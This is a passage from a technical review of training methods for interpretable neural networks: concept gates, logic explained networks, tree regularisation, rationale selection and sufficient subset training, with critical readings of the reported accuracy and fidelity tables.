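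Other recent results are hard to compare with these because each study limits something different. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at an NEC of about 30. Its model generates the final-layer weights with a second network and uses sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can output exact zeros. It was the most accurate of the sparse models in most cases. A sparse version of the standard classifier did poorly, so the small drop in accuracy that Wong and colleagues found on ImageNet doesn't hold for every network and dataset.

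*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strictly limits the number of active concepts. With ten, its model reached 34.6% accuracy on ImageNet, more than double the baseline but less than half of M-CBM's accuracy at an NCC of 5. The two results aren't directly comparable because the extractors and counting methods differ. Still, a gap this large suggests that accuracy depends at least as much on how a model obtains and scores its concepts as on how many it can use.

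Some researchers limit the total number of concepts instead. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), accuracy had nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts, and the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts for each dataset. Its models matched the accuracy of the black box they learned from on most datasets, came within two points on dog and skin-lesion images, and did better on flowers. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. Most of these tasks have few classes, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for ImageNet.

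### Switching concepts off for each image

A penalty on the weights shortens the list for each class but hardly reduces the number of concepts in the whole model. At an NCC of 5, M-CBM still uses 271 of its 278 concepts on CUB. Even with only five nonzero weights per class, a model with 1,000 classes has 5,000 of them, which is more than enough to use each of 3,000 concepts at least once. The penalty depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether two classes share a concept or use two different ones.

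Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, add a gate that can switch each concept off for a particular image. They find the concepts by factorising the network's features into non-negative parts, and measure how similar an image's features are to each concept. If $s_k(x)$ is the similarity for concept $k$, the gate outputs

$$\pi_k(x) = \max(0,\ s_k(x) - o_k),$$

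where training sets the offset $o_k$. With an offset of 0.4, similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0. This is soft-thresholding again, but it now acts on the concept scores of one image, and each concept has its own threshold. The training loss has two elastic net penalties, one on the final weights and one on the gates' outputs:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_\pi R_\alpha(\pi(x)) + \lambda_w R_\alpha(W).$$

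The final layer relied too much on single concepts, so Schrodi and colleagues also switched off a random 20% of the gate outputs during training. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of concepts that can affect any class score for an image.

| Model | ImageNet | Concepts | CUB | Concepts | Places-365 | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 80.9 | | 76.7 | | 53.69 | |
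| Label-free | 78.09 | 4,238 of 4,521 | 74.38 | 212 of 212 | 50.67 | 1,820 of 2,008 |
| Weight penalty only | 79.60 | 2,999.5 of 3,000 | 74.64 | 200 of 200 | 51.90 | 1,825 of 1,825 |
| Weight penalty and gates | 79.03 | 21 of 3,000 | 74.58 | 81 of 200 | 50.86 | 51 of 1,825 |

On ImageNet, the gates reduce the number of concepts per image from practically all 3,000 to 21, and accuracy falls by 0.6 points. On Places-365, a larger set of scenes, accuracy falls by one point. On CUB the loss is negligible, but the model still uses 81 concepts per image, which isn't a short list. The gated model also differs in its random switching-off, so the gates alone don't account for these losses.

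Gates help more with some questions than others. If a reader asks only why the model predicted "ostrich", the weight penalty has already shortened the list of weights for that class. Explaining why the model didn't predict another bird requires the lists for other classes too. Those lists can involve any concept in the model unless gates limit all 1,000 classes to the same 21 or so concepts.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compare three kinds of gate. The first passes a number through a sigmoid, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and penalises the result with L1. The second is the hard-concrete gate described at the start, and the third is a random on-off switch with a learned probability. A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so a concept counts as active only if its gate exceeds a threshold. Panousis and Marcos then freeze the gates and retrain the final layer on the remaining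 concepts, because removing concepts without refitting works badly, as it does when trimming a dense layer. They find that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in concept precision, the share of active concepts that are present in the image.

The design of these gates may contribute to the problem. In Schrodi and colleagues' model, a gate depends only on the similarity to its own concept. In Panousis and Marcos's model, each gate takes the entire image embedding (the list of numbers the extractor computes for the image) as input and is trained only on the class labels. Nothing in this training ties the gate for "striped wing" to striped wings, so it can open for anything that helps identify the class, and the explanation will still list "striped wing".

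## Training experiments with logical rules and decision trees

The sparse final layers in the previous section compute weighted sums of concepts, which can't express some simple rules. One such rule is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. If a weighted sum is above a threshold when either concept is present alone, but not when both are absent, it must also be above the threshold when both are present, even though XOR is then false. Logical rules and decision trees can express such combinations, so several research groups have trained neural networks so that a short rule or a small tree can describe them. In most of these experiments the network still makes the predictions, so it matters how often the rule or tree agrees with it.

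### From a network to a rule

Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, extract rules from networks that take named concepts as inputs. The method has five steps:

1. Express every input as a concept score between 0 and 1. A blood pressure reading, for example, becomes five concepts, from "very low" to "very high". For images, a separate network first scores the concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model.
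2. Train the network with an L1 penalty on its weights, and prune (remove) connections or concepts with little weight.
3. Run the network on the data and round every concept score and output to 0 or 1, usually at 0.5.
4. Collect the rounded values in an "empirical truth table", with one row for each combination of concepts that occurs in the data.
5. For each row with an output of 1, write a clause that joins all the remaining concepts with "and", putting "not" before those that are 0. Then join the clauses with "or".

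Logicians call the result a rule in disjunctive normal form. Suppose a network has learned XOR for concepts A and B. An input with scores of 0.2 and 0.7 rounds to 0 and 1, the network outputs 1, and the clause is "not A and B". Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give "A and not B". The other two combinations have an output of 0 and add nothing, so the rule is

$$(\neg A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge \neg B),$$

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". It has two clauses and four terms.

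Pruning shortens the rule because every clause includes every remaining concept, even those that don't affect the output. The rule for XOR needs only two clauses of two terms each. If an irrelevant concept C stays in the network, each clause gets a third term and splits into one clause with C and one with "not C", if both cases occur in the data. The rule then has four clauses and 12 terms. With two irrelevant concepts, it has eight clauses and 32 terms. Standard algorithms for simplifying formulas can merge such pairs when both halves are in the table. Ciravegna and colleagues also suggest keeping only the most frequent clauses, since rare ones may come from outliers.

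A demonstration on Ecosyste.ms' *Logic Explained Networks* page trains a network on XOR with two irrelevant inputs and prunes two of the four inputs halfway through. Training accuracy falls from 97.6% to 81.9% within two passes through the data, presumably because the remaining weights had adapted to the deleted inputs. Accuracy recovers to 98.8% by the end of training, and the program extracts the correct four-term rule.

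### What to prune

Ciravegna and colleagues test three kinds of network, which differ mainly in their pruning. The ψ network allows each unit only a few incoming connections, typically two to nine. Each unit then has a short rule, and the method combines these rules into one for the output. In *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) attribute the ψ network's limited accuracy to this extreme pruning.

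In the μ network, pruning removes only input concepts. The method divides the overall size of each concept's outgoing weights by the largest such size and drops the concept if the result is below 0.5. The hidden units can combine the remaining concepts in any way, so they have no readable rules.

The ReLU network keeps all its connections. For a given input, each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the concepts. The method explains the example using the concepts with the largest weights in that sum. This pruning affects only the explanation, so it does not reduce accuracy, but the important concepts can differ between examples, which makes the combined rule for a class longer.

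### Choosing concepts with an entropy penalty

A μ network has one set of concepts for all classes, although different classes may need different ones. Ciravegna and colleagues get round this by training a small network for each class. The entropy-based layer of Barbiero and colleagues instead gives each class its own concept shares within a single network. If $\gamma_j$ is the relevance score of concept $j$ (the sum of its absolute weights, as before), its share is

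$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma_i/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how strongly differences between scores affect the shares. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by the largest share gives 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so only the first concept passes the threshold of 0.5 and appears in the rule.

The rescaled share of a concept is $e^{-(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_j)/\tau}$, so a concept passes if its score is within about $0.69\tau$ of the highest. With the same three scores, two concepts pass at a temperature of 2 and all three pass at a temperature of 3. A developer can lengthen or shorten the rule by changing the temperature, although training can partly cancel the effect by making the weights larger or smaller.

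The formula may also explain why L1 worked less well than entropy for Barbiero and colleagues. An L1 penalty lowers all positive scores at the same rate if each concept has the same number of nonzero weights, but the shares depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 1 from each positive score in the example leaves scores of 1, 0 and 0 and shares of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the weakest concept's share rises. The entropy penalty widens the gap between the top two scores by raising the highest and lowering the middle one.

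With a large $\lambda$, the entropy penalty would work against correct rules that need several concepts, such as XOR, which a network can't compute from one concept. In the XOR example for their software library, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00001, and the program finds the correct rule with both concepts.

### Accuracy on four datasets

Ciravegna and colleagues compared their networks with decision trees and with Bayesian rule lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules. They used four datasets:

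- MIMIC-II contains records of intensive-care patients. The task is to predict from 90 features whether a patient will be alive after 28 days.
- V-Dem describes political institutions in 202 countries since 1789. One network predicts 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 detailed indicators. A second network uses the indices to predict whether the country is an electoral democracy.
- In the odd/even task, an image network recognises handwritten digits, and the logic network decides from the ten digit scores whether the number is even.
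- CUB is the set of bird photographs from the previous section, here with 108 concepts and 200 species.

The table shows the accuracy of the models in percent.

| Dataset | Tree | Rule list | ψ | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 77.53 | 76.40 | 77.19 | 80.00 | 80.11 |
| V-Dem | 85.61 | 91.23 | 89.78 | 90.40 | 92.08 |
| Odd/even | 99.75 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.83 | 99.88 |
| CUB | 81.62 | 90.79 | 91.92 | 92.21 | 92.29 |

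The ReLU network is the most accurate on every dataset, but its lead over the better of the two older methods is under three points on MIMIC-II and under two on the others. On CUB, Barbiero and colleagues report 92.95% accuracy for their entropy-based network and 93.10% for an ordinary neural network, so making the network explainable lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points.

The comparison with trees is less informative than it looks, because Ciravegna and colleagues limited the trees to five levels to keep their rules comparable in length, and a larger tree might be more accurate. That limit can't have applied to CUB, since a five-level tree has at most 32 leaves, so it could predict at most 32 of the 200 species. Barbiero and colleagues report the same 81.62% accuracy for trees on CUB but give the limit as 30 levels.

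The CUB accuracies are also surprisingly high. The dense ResNet-50 in the previous section reached 86.6%, and the image network here is a ResNet10, which has far fewer layers. The labels may be part of the reason. Ciravegna and colleagues gave all images of a species the same concept labels, marking a concept as present if at least half of the species' images had it. A model that received these labels directly could almost look up the species, although the paper describes concept scores that the ResNet10 predicts from the photographs. The figures can't be averages over 200 yes-or-no decisions, because always answering "no" would be right 99.5% of the time. They are best used only to compare models within the same study.

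### Short rules and correct rules

Ciravegna and colleagues counted the terms in each rule and tested the rules on unseen data. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average number of terms and the second is the rule's error in percent.

| Dataset | Tree | Rule list | ψ | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 66.6 / 30.9 | 57.7 / 29.4 | 20.6 / 50.5 | 15.8 / 28.2 | 39.5 / 29.7 |
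| V-Dem | 30.2 / 14.6 | 145.7 / 8.8 | 5.4 / 32.9 | 9.1 / 11.8 | 18.4 / 9.8 |
| Odd/even | 47.5 / 0.3 | 1,352.3 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 34.4 | 80.5 / 0.3 | 73.3 / 0.3 |
| CUB | 45.9 / 10.6 | 8.9 / 4.0 | 16.0 / 23.9 | 14.7 / 6.3 | 60.6 / 12.0 |

On MIMIC-II, the μ network's rules are the shortest and most accurate. On V-Dem, the ψ network's rules are even shorter, but they are wrong about a third of the time. On CUB, the rule lists are shorter and more accurate than the rules from all three networks, although extracting rules from the networks was ten to a thousand times faster than learning a rule list.

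The errors in this table aren't comparable with the accuracies in the previous one. A decision tree is both the model and the rule, so its accuracy should be the same either way. But trees have an accuracy of 81.62% as models and 89.36% as rules on CUB, and 77.53% as models and 69.15% as rules on MIMIC-II. The two tables must therefore use different measures of accuracy.

The odd/even task shows that the length of a correct rule can depend heavily on which concepts remain. One rule from a μ network defines an even number with five terms:

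$$\neg\text{One} \wedge \neg\text{Three} \wedge \neg\text{Five} \wedge \neg\text{Seven} \wedge \neg\text{Nine}.$$

This works because pruning left only the odd digits. All even numbers then have the same row of five zeros in the truth table, so one clause covers them all. A rule from a ReLU network keeps all ten digits and has one clause for each even digit. Each clause requires one digit to be present and nine to be absent, which makes 50 terms in total. Both rules are correct. If pruning had left only the even digits, the same procedure would have produced five clauses and 25 terms.

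The five-term rule is among the best that Ciravegna and colleagues found. The μ networks averaged 80.5 terms on this task, more than the 50 needed for five complete clauses. The digit recogniser probably sometimes marks two digits or none, and each new combination can add a clause. A person could write "zero, two, four, six or eight" with five terms, but only by knowing that an image contains exactly one digit, which isn't in the truth table.

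### How well the rules match the networks

In Ciravegna and colleagues' measurements, the networks' explanations did not perfectly match their predictions, although the researchers present the networks as interpretable by design and write that explanations from such a network will match its predictions perfectly. The next table gives percentages for fidelity on unseen data and for consistency, which measures how often the same concepts appear in the rules when the models are retrained on different parts of the data or from different starting weights.

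| Dataset | Fidelity: ψ | μ | ReLU | Consistency: tree | Rule list | μ | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 51.63 | 88.37 | 75.62 | 40.49 | 30.48 | 71.43 | 53.75 |
| V-Dem | 69.67 | 94.73 | 96.36 | 72.00 | 73.33 | 41.67 | 64.62 |
| Odd/even | 65.68 | 99.83 | 99.85 | 41.67 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CUB | 77.34 | 95.21 | 89.28 | 21.47 | 42.86 | 76.92 | 44.17 |

On MIMIC-II, the μ network and its rule give different predictions for more than one patient in nine. Rounding is one cause, because the network treats concept scores of 0.51 and 0.99 differently, while the rule rounds both to 1. A developer could avoid the mismatch by deploying only the rule, as with the rules taken from tree ensembles, but would then have to accept the rule's accuracy.

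The ψ network has the lowest fidelity of the three on all four datasets, and on MIMIC-II its rules match its predictions only about half the time. It was supposed to be the most readable, since every unit has a rule, but those rules are of little use if the units, once rounded to yes or no, no longer behave like the network.

Barbiero and colleagues report a consistency of only 28.75% for the entropy-based network on MIMIC-II, so a hospital that retrained it on slightly different records would often get a rule about different concepts, though each rule might still describe its own network correctly. When several concepts could replace one another, small changes in the data can change which one the penalty keeps. Treating a concept in a rule as a medical finding would therefore be risky.

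Readers could easily misread the sample rules. One μ network predicts death for older stroke patients *without* atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. When Ciravegna and colleagues trained a μ network to imitate a black box on the same data, one of its rules predicted death for stroke patients *with* atrial fibrillation. Each clause has to record every remaining concept as present or absent, and rarer clauses may have been dropped, so "not atrial fibrillation" need not mean that the absence of the condition makes death more likely.

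The method is post-hoc when the μ network imitates a black box. On MIMIC-II, the network matched 79.44% of the black box's predictions. Ciravegna and colleagues give the fidelity of its extracted rule as 88.37%, so the rule apparently matched the black box better than the network did. They give the same figure for the μ network that explained its own predictions. These results are too odd to show much about how well the method works on black boxes.

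### Penalising the size of a decision tree

Logic explained networks encourage short rules only indirectly, by limiting concepts. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measure the length of the explanation during training and penalise it. They want a person to be able to work through a prediction by hand, and they point out that a list of relevant features isn't enough for this, because it leaves out how the features combine. Their penalty, tree regularisation, works as follows:

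1. Run the network on a set of training examples and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces these predictions.
3. Count how many questions each example has to pass through before it reaches a leaf. The average is the penalty.

If half the patients reach a leaf after one question and the other half after three, the average path length is 2. Wu and colleagues chose this measure over the total number of nodes, which could penalise an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly and needs a long branch only for a few unusual ones.

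Gradient descent can't use the penalty directly, because fitting a tree isn't a smooth function of the network's weights. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict the path length from the main network's weights $W$. If $\hat\Omega(W)$ is this prediction, the main network minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\hat\Omega(W).$$

The second network learns from sets of weights the main network had during training, each paired with its true path length. Early on there are too few examples, so Wu and colleagues add random weights and weights from other training runs. Later they discard old examples because the main network's weights have changed too much since then. With these measures, the method works for networks with hundreds of units. Updating the second network every time would nearly double the training time on a speech task, but updating it once every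 25 passes through the data adds about 4%.

The first test of tree regularisation used points in a square, with a curved boundary between two classes. A strong L1 or squared penalty made the boundary too simple to be accurate. Tree regularisation produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical steps, which a decision tree can describe with few questions.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a series of measurements one step at a time. The data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 53,236 patients with HIV, and speech recordings in which the network had to detect sounds such as "b" and "g". The table shows how much higher the AUC was with tree regularisation than with L1 or squared penalties at the same path length.

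| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low immune cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble keeping to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Speech sounds | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

These gains are large, but they apply only to models with short paths. With a weak enough penalty, all the networks perform alike. L1 was also at a disadvantage because it reduces the number and size of weights, while Wu and colleagues judged the result by tree size. A network with few weights can still have a slanted boundary, which a tree needs many questions to approximate. The results support penalising the size of the explanation people will read, at least when that explanation is a tree.

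A sepsis specialist reviewed two of the trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation used four measurements related to breathing, which the specialist found sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. These predictions led to hypotheses about missing variables, so the tree was useful even though its logic looked wrong. However, the review reflects one clinician's opinion and did not test whether people can predict the network's output.

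The trees were also fairly stable under a strong penalty. On an artificial task, seven of ten training runs produced trees with the same structure. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape.

### When no small tree fits

A developer who wants a readable model could train a small tree directly on the data, but Wu and colleagues report that such trees were usually less accurate than the regularised networks. However, the accuracy they report is that of the networks, and the trees that people read to understand the networks agree with them on only 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement is lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree and the network differ on almost one patient in five. If the network's yes-or-no predictions are more accurate than its tree's, the difference must come from cases where the two disagree and the tree is wrong.

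*One way to think about ML transparency*, a LessWrong post, therefore concludes that people can't, strictly speaking, simulate such a network, though the tree gives them a rough idea of why it produces its outputs. Tree regularisation is a hybrid by the definition used here, because the training is designed for interpretability but the tree is a separate model that approximates the network. Rudin's objections to such models therefore still apply, although the tree may approximate the network better than a tree of the same size would approximate an unpenalised network.

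Training with a penalty can select the simplest of several accurate networks, but on a hard task even that network may have a boundary too complicated for a small tree. Even the trees that Wu and colleagues call small enough to work through by hand can require up to 25 questions for an average case. For photographs, the questions would also be about single pixels, and they leave such inputs to future work.

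Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in the longer version of the study, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, that a small tree with, say, 95% fidelity may not exist. They propose dividing the inputs into regions that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fitting a separate tree in each. The penalty then applies only to the region with the longest average path. Penalising the sum over all regions worked badly, because the network could lower it by giving everyone in one region the same prediction. If the path lengths are 1 and 5, for example, shrinking the shorter path to 0 lowers the sum but not the maximum, which falls only if the more complicated region gets simpler. Each patient's prediction now has a short tree, but understanding the whole model requires reading all the trees.

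Training the tree itself by gradient descent also avoids a mismatch between network and tree, because the tree makes the predictions instead of imitating a network. In a soft tree, each example reaches many leaves with different weights, so a reader may have to follow many paths to understand one prediction. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) adds a penalty that concentrates each example's weight on a few leaves, and reports that this can also improve performance. But each question in these trees concerns a weighted combination of input features rather than a single one, so a path with four questions can still take a long time to read if every question involves dozens of features.

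## Training experiments in which the model marks the inputs it relied on

Short rules and trees work well when the inputs are blood pressure readings or named concepts. On raw text or photographs, they would have to refer to single words or pixels. Several research groups have instead trained networks to mark the part of each input that a prediction relies on, with a penalty that controls how much they mark. The length of an explanation is the number of marked words or pixels, usually reported as an average share of the input.

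### Predicting from a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and picks some of its words, called the rationale. A predictor then sees only those words. If $z_t$ is 1 when the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise, training minimises

$$(\text{prediction} - \text{label})^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

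The first penalty counts the selected words. The second counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours phrases over scattered words. In the main experiments, $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$. Four neighbouring words in the middle of a text then incur a total penalty of $8\lambda_1$, while four isolated words incur $20\lambda_1$.

Gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice of words, and an average review of 145 words has $2^{145}$ possible selections, too many to evaluate. Lei and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, which samples a few selections at random, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely. The training signal is noisy because all the words in a selection share a single loss as feedback.

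Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When the selector picked 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a network that ranked words by attention (learned weights for how much each word counts). But a beer's ratings tend to rise and fall together, and the researchers had chosen reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. On ordinary reviews, the selector would probably pick more words about the wrong aspect.

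A second experiment, on finding similar questions in a technical forum, shows how performance depends on the length of the marked text. The performance score is higher when relevant questions rank nearer the top.

| Text used | Share of words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body of the question | 89.9% | 53.0 |
| Selected words, short version | 11.6% | 54.6 |
| Selected words, longer version | 32.8% | 55.6 |
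| Title | 10.1% | 60.0 |

Using a selected tenth of the words worked slightly better than using the full body, which often contained irrelevant details. But the selector could also pick words from the title, and the title alone worked much better than any selection in the table.

### A gate that gradient descent can train

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no choice with a gate called HardKuma. Like the hard-concrete gate described at the start, HardKuma stretches and clips a random number so that gradients can pass through the draws. For each word, the selector sets two numbers that determine the shape of the random number's distribution. If both are 0.5 and the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the gate is exactly 0 in 16% of draws, exactly 1 in 21%, and in between in the rest.

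The expected number of selected words has a simple formula,

$$\sum_i \big(1 - P(z_i = 0)\big),$$

to which the gate in the example adds 0.84. This lets the developer choose a target length instead of guessing a penalty strength. If $R$ is the expected share of selected text and $r$ is the target, the penalty is $\lambda(R - r)$, and training adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes along. The penalty strength rises while the model selects too much and falls when it selects too little.

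On film-review sentences with five classes, from very negative to very positive, Bastings and colleagues' model reached 45.8% test accuracy with about 40% of the text. A model trained with REINFORCE reached 42.2%, and one that read the full text reached 47.4%. Bastings and colleagues' model was therefore 1.6 points behind the full-text model on the test data, and the match they report at this length held only on the validation data. Sentences are a hard case for this approach because few of their words can be left out.

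### Aiming for a fixed length

Later work changed the length penalty again. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) charges nothing until the rationale passes a set length. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, penalise the squared distance from a target:

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_i m_i - pL\Big)^2,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a selected input, $L$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the desired share. For a text of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and a share of 10%, the target is 25.6. Selecting 36 tokens costs about $108\lambda$, and selecting 16 costs $92\lambda$, so the model also pays for an explanation that is too short.

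The experiments used pretrained networks of three sizes. IMDB is a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. For images, the selector picks from 196 square patches. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and share selected | Network | Whole input | Selection | Selection, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 10% | large | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
| | medium | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| | small | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
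| CIFAR-10, 15% | large | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| | medium | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| | small | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 classes), 15% | large | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| | medium | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| | small | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

A tenth of a film review is almost enough to classify it, while the image models lose between 2 and 26 points of accuracy when trained without a teacher. According to Dai and Goebel, the smaller networks lose so much because the selector can't learn which inputs matter until the predictor can use them, and the predictor can't learn from bad selections. The last column shows the results when the smaller models also learned to imitate the selections and predictions of a teacher, a large model that was already trained. On CIFAR-10, this raised the small network's accuracy from 79.7% to 93.6% with the same share of patches. Most of its loss therefore came from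 the difficulty of training rather than from a lack of information in 15% of the image.

Dai and Goebel also reject agreement with human labels, the test that Lei and colleagues used. Suppose a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. No doctor would mark the name as a reason, but a rationale that includes it correctly shows what the model used, and readers can then see that they shouldn't rely on the prediction.

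As in InterpretCC, the predictor receives only the selected inputs. But the selector receives the full input, so its choice of words can itself reveal the label (see the later section on this problem).

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

A rationale model has to predict from its selection. A network that predicts from the whole input can instead mark a sufficient reason. Write $S$ for the marked set, $x$ for the original input, and $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ for a mixture that keeps the values in $S$ and takes all others from $z$. If $f$ gives the predicted class, the three kinds of sufficient reason that Bassan and colleagues distinguish have these exact definitions:

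- **Baseline:** $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for one fixed $z$, such as an all-black image.
- **Probabilistic:** $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the other inputs are drawn from a stated distribution.
- **Robust:** $f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$ for every $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$.

These definitions can give very different answers. For example, a model might output "yes" when $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is above 1.5, so an input of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 scores 3.4. If the baseline is zero, the first input is a sufficient reason because it contributes 2 by itself. It is also sufficient if the other inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, whereas fixing no inputs keeps the "yes" in only 74% of draws. But if each input can move by at most 0.12, the score can't fall below 2.92, so the empty set is a robust sufficient reason. This is the shortest possible explanation,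 but the reader can't learn from it which input mattered.

### Training a network to mark a sufficient reason

Because finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable in general, Bassan and colleagues train the network to output one. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), works as follows:

1. The network reads the whole input and produces two outputs from the same hidden layers: a prediction, and a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for every input.
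2. The inputs with $m_i$ of at least 0.5 form the marked set $S$.
3. The method keeps the inputs in $S$, changes the others, and runs the network a second time.

How the third step changes the unmarked inputs depends on the kind of sufficiency: a fixed baseline, random values, or an adversarial attack that looks for the most harmful change within $\epsilon$. The loss is

$$\text{CE}\big(h(x), \text{label}\big) + \text{CE}\big(h(x_S; z_{\bar S}), f(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

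where $h$ gives the class probabilities and CE is cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second asks the network to make the same prediction on the changed input, and the third is an L1 penalty on the marks. (The second term can have its own weight, which Bassan and colleagues set to 1 throughout.)

The predictor also receives the unmarked inputs, unlike in a rationale model. The marked inputs may therefore not be the ones the network relied on, so the marking needs testing.

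### Results on images

Bassan and colleagues compared SST with three post-hoc methods. Anchors searches for a small set of inputs that keeps the prediction unchanged in most random variants. SIS (sufficient input subsets) masks inputs one at a time to find a small set that is enough for a confident prediction. Gradient search fits a mask to one image by gradient descent. In the table, the first number is the average percentage of the image marked, and the second is the percentage of explanations that passed a test of robust sufficiency.

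| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 / 97.51 | 20.88 / 86.47 | 20.29 / 88.94 |
| SIS | 2.35 / 98.08 | 0.87 / 84.64 | 0.15 / 77.32 |
| Gradient search | 40.36 / 97.56 | 60.70 / 92.41 | 78.97 / 90.92 |
| SST | 1.42 / 99.28 | 12.99 / 90.43 | 0.46 / 80.88 |
| Change in accuracy with SST | +0.15 points | −1.96 points | −4.7 points |

On MNIST, SST's explanations are smaller and more often sufficient than those of the other methods, and accuracy rises slightly. On ImageNet, its explanations are sufficient less often than those of Anchors and gradient search, and the model loses 4.7 points of accuracy. Bassan and colleagues conclude that SST's explanations are consistently smaller or more faithful, or both. The ImageNet results fit this claim because Anchors marks 44 times as much of the image as SST does. But the claim would be false only if another method's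 explanations were both smaller and more faithful. Nearly one in five of SST's ImageNet explanations is insufficient, and readers can't tell which ones from the explanations alone.

Passing the test means only that an attack found no change to the unmarked pixels that altered the prediction, and a stronger attack might find one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes a stricter standard, in which a verifier proves that the set of inputs is sufficient.

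SST's clearest advantage is speed. It explains an ImageNet prediction in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while Anchors takes two minutes and the other two methods take over four. Training takes 80 hours instead of 21. Compared with Anchors, SST makes up the extra training time after roughly 1,800 explanations.

### Why so few pixels are enough

On MNIST, 1.42% of the image is 11 pixels. In the robust test, every other pixel stays within 0.12 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1, so the digit is still clearly visible, and the result doesn't show that the network can recognise a digit from 11 pixels alone. When Bassan and colleagues set the other pixels to zero instead, only 11.82% of the same model's explanations were sufficient. All three post-hoc methods did better on that test, with SIS reaching 46.1%.

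A model trained for the zero baseline passed it 96.52% of the time, but it had to mark 23.69% of the pixels and lost 1.26 points of accuracy. The difference is even larger on CIFAR-10:

| What the other pixels do | Share marked | Share sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Vary at random within 0.12 | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| Change adversarially within 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% |
| Become zero | 50.8% | 89.77% |
| Vary at random over the full range | 50.75% | 15.95% |

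The very short explanations therefore depend on leaving the rest of the picture almost intact. A reader who sees a few highlighted pixels will probably assume that the network doesn't need the others, which is close to baseline sufficiency and is false for these models. A network that withstands small changes to every pixel could even pass the robust test with no pixels marked. It would be useful to know how often the empty set passes, because a short explanation is informative only if it passes more often than the empty set does.

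### Results on text

For text, Bassan and colleagues trained one model to handle inputs in which a neutral mask token replaces each unmarked word, and another to handle inputs in which random words replace the unmarked ones. In the SNLI task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All figures are percentages.

| Method | IMDB: marked | Sufficient, mask token | Sufficient, random words | SNLI: marked | Sufficient, mask token | Sufficient, random words |
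|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10 | 40.24 | 35.24 |
| SIS | 22.57 | 97.89 | 88.97 | 12.74 | 49.29 | 44.84 |
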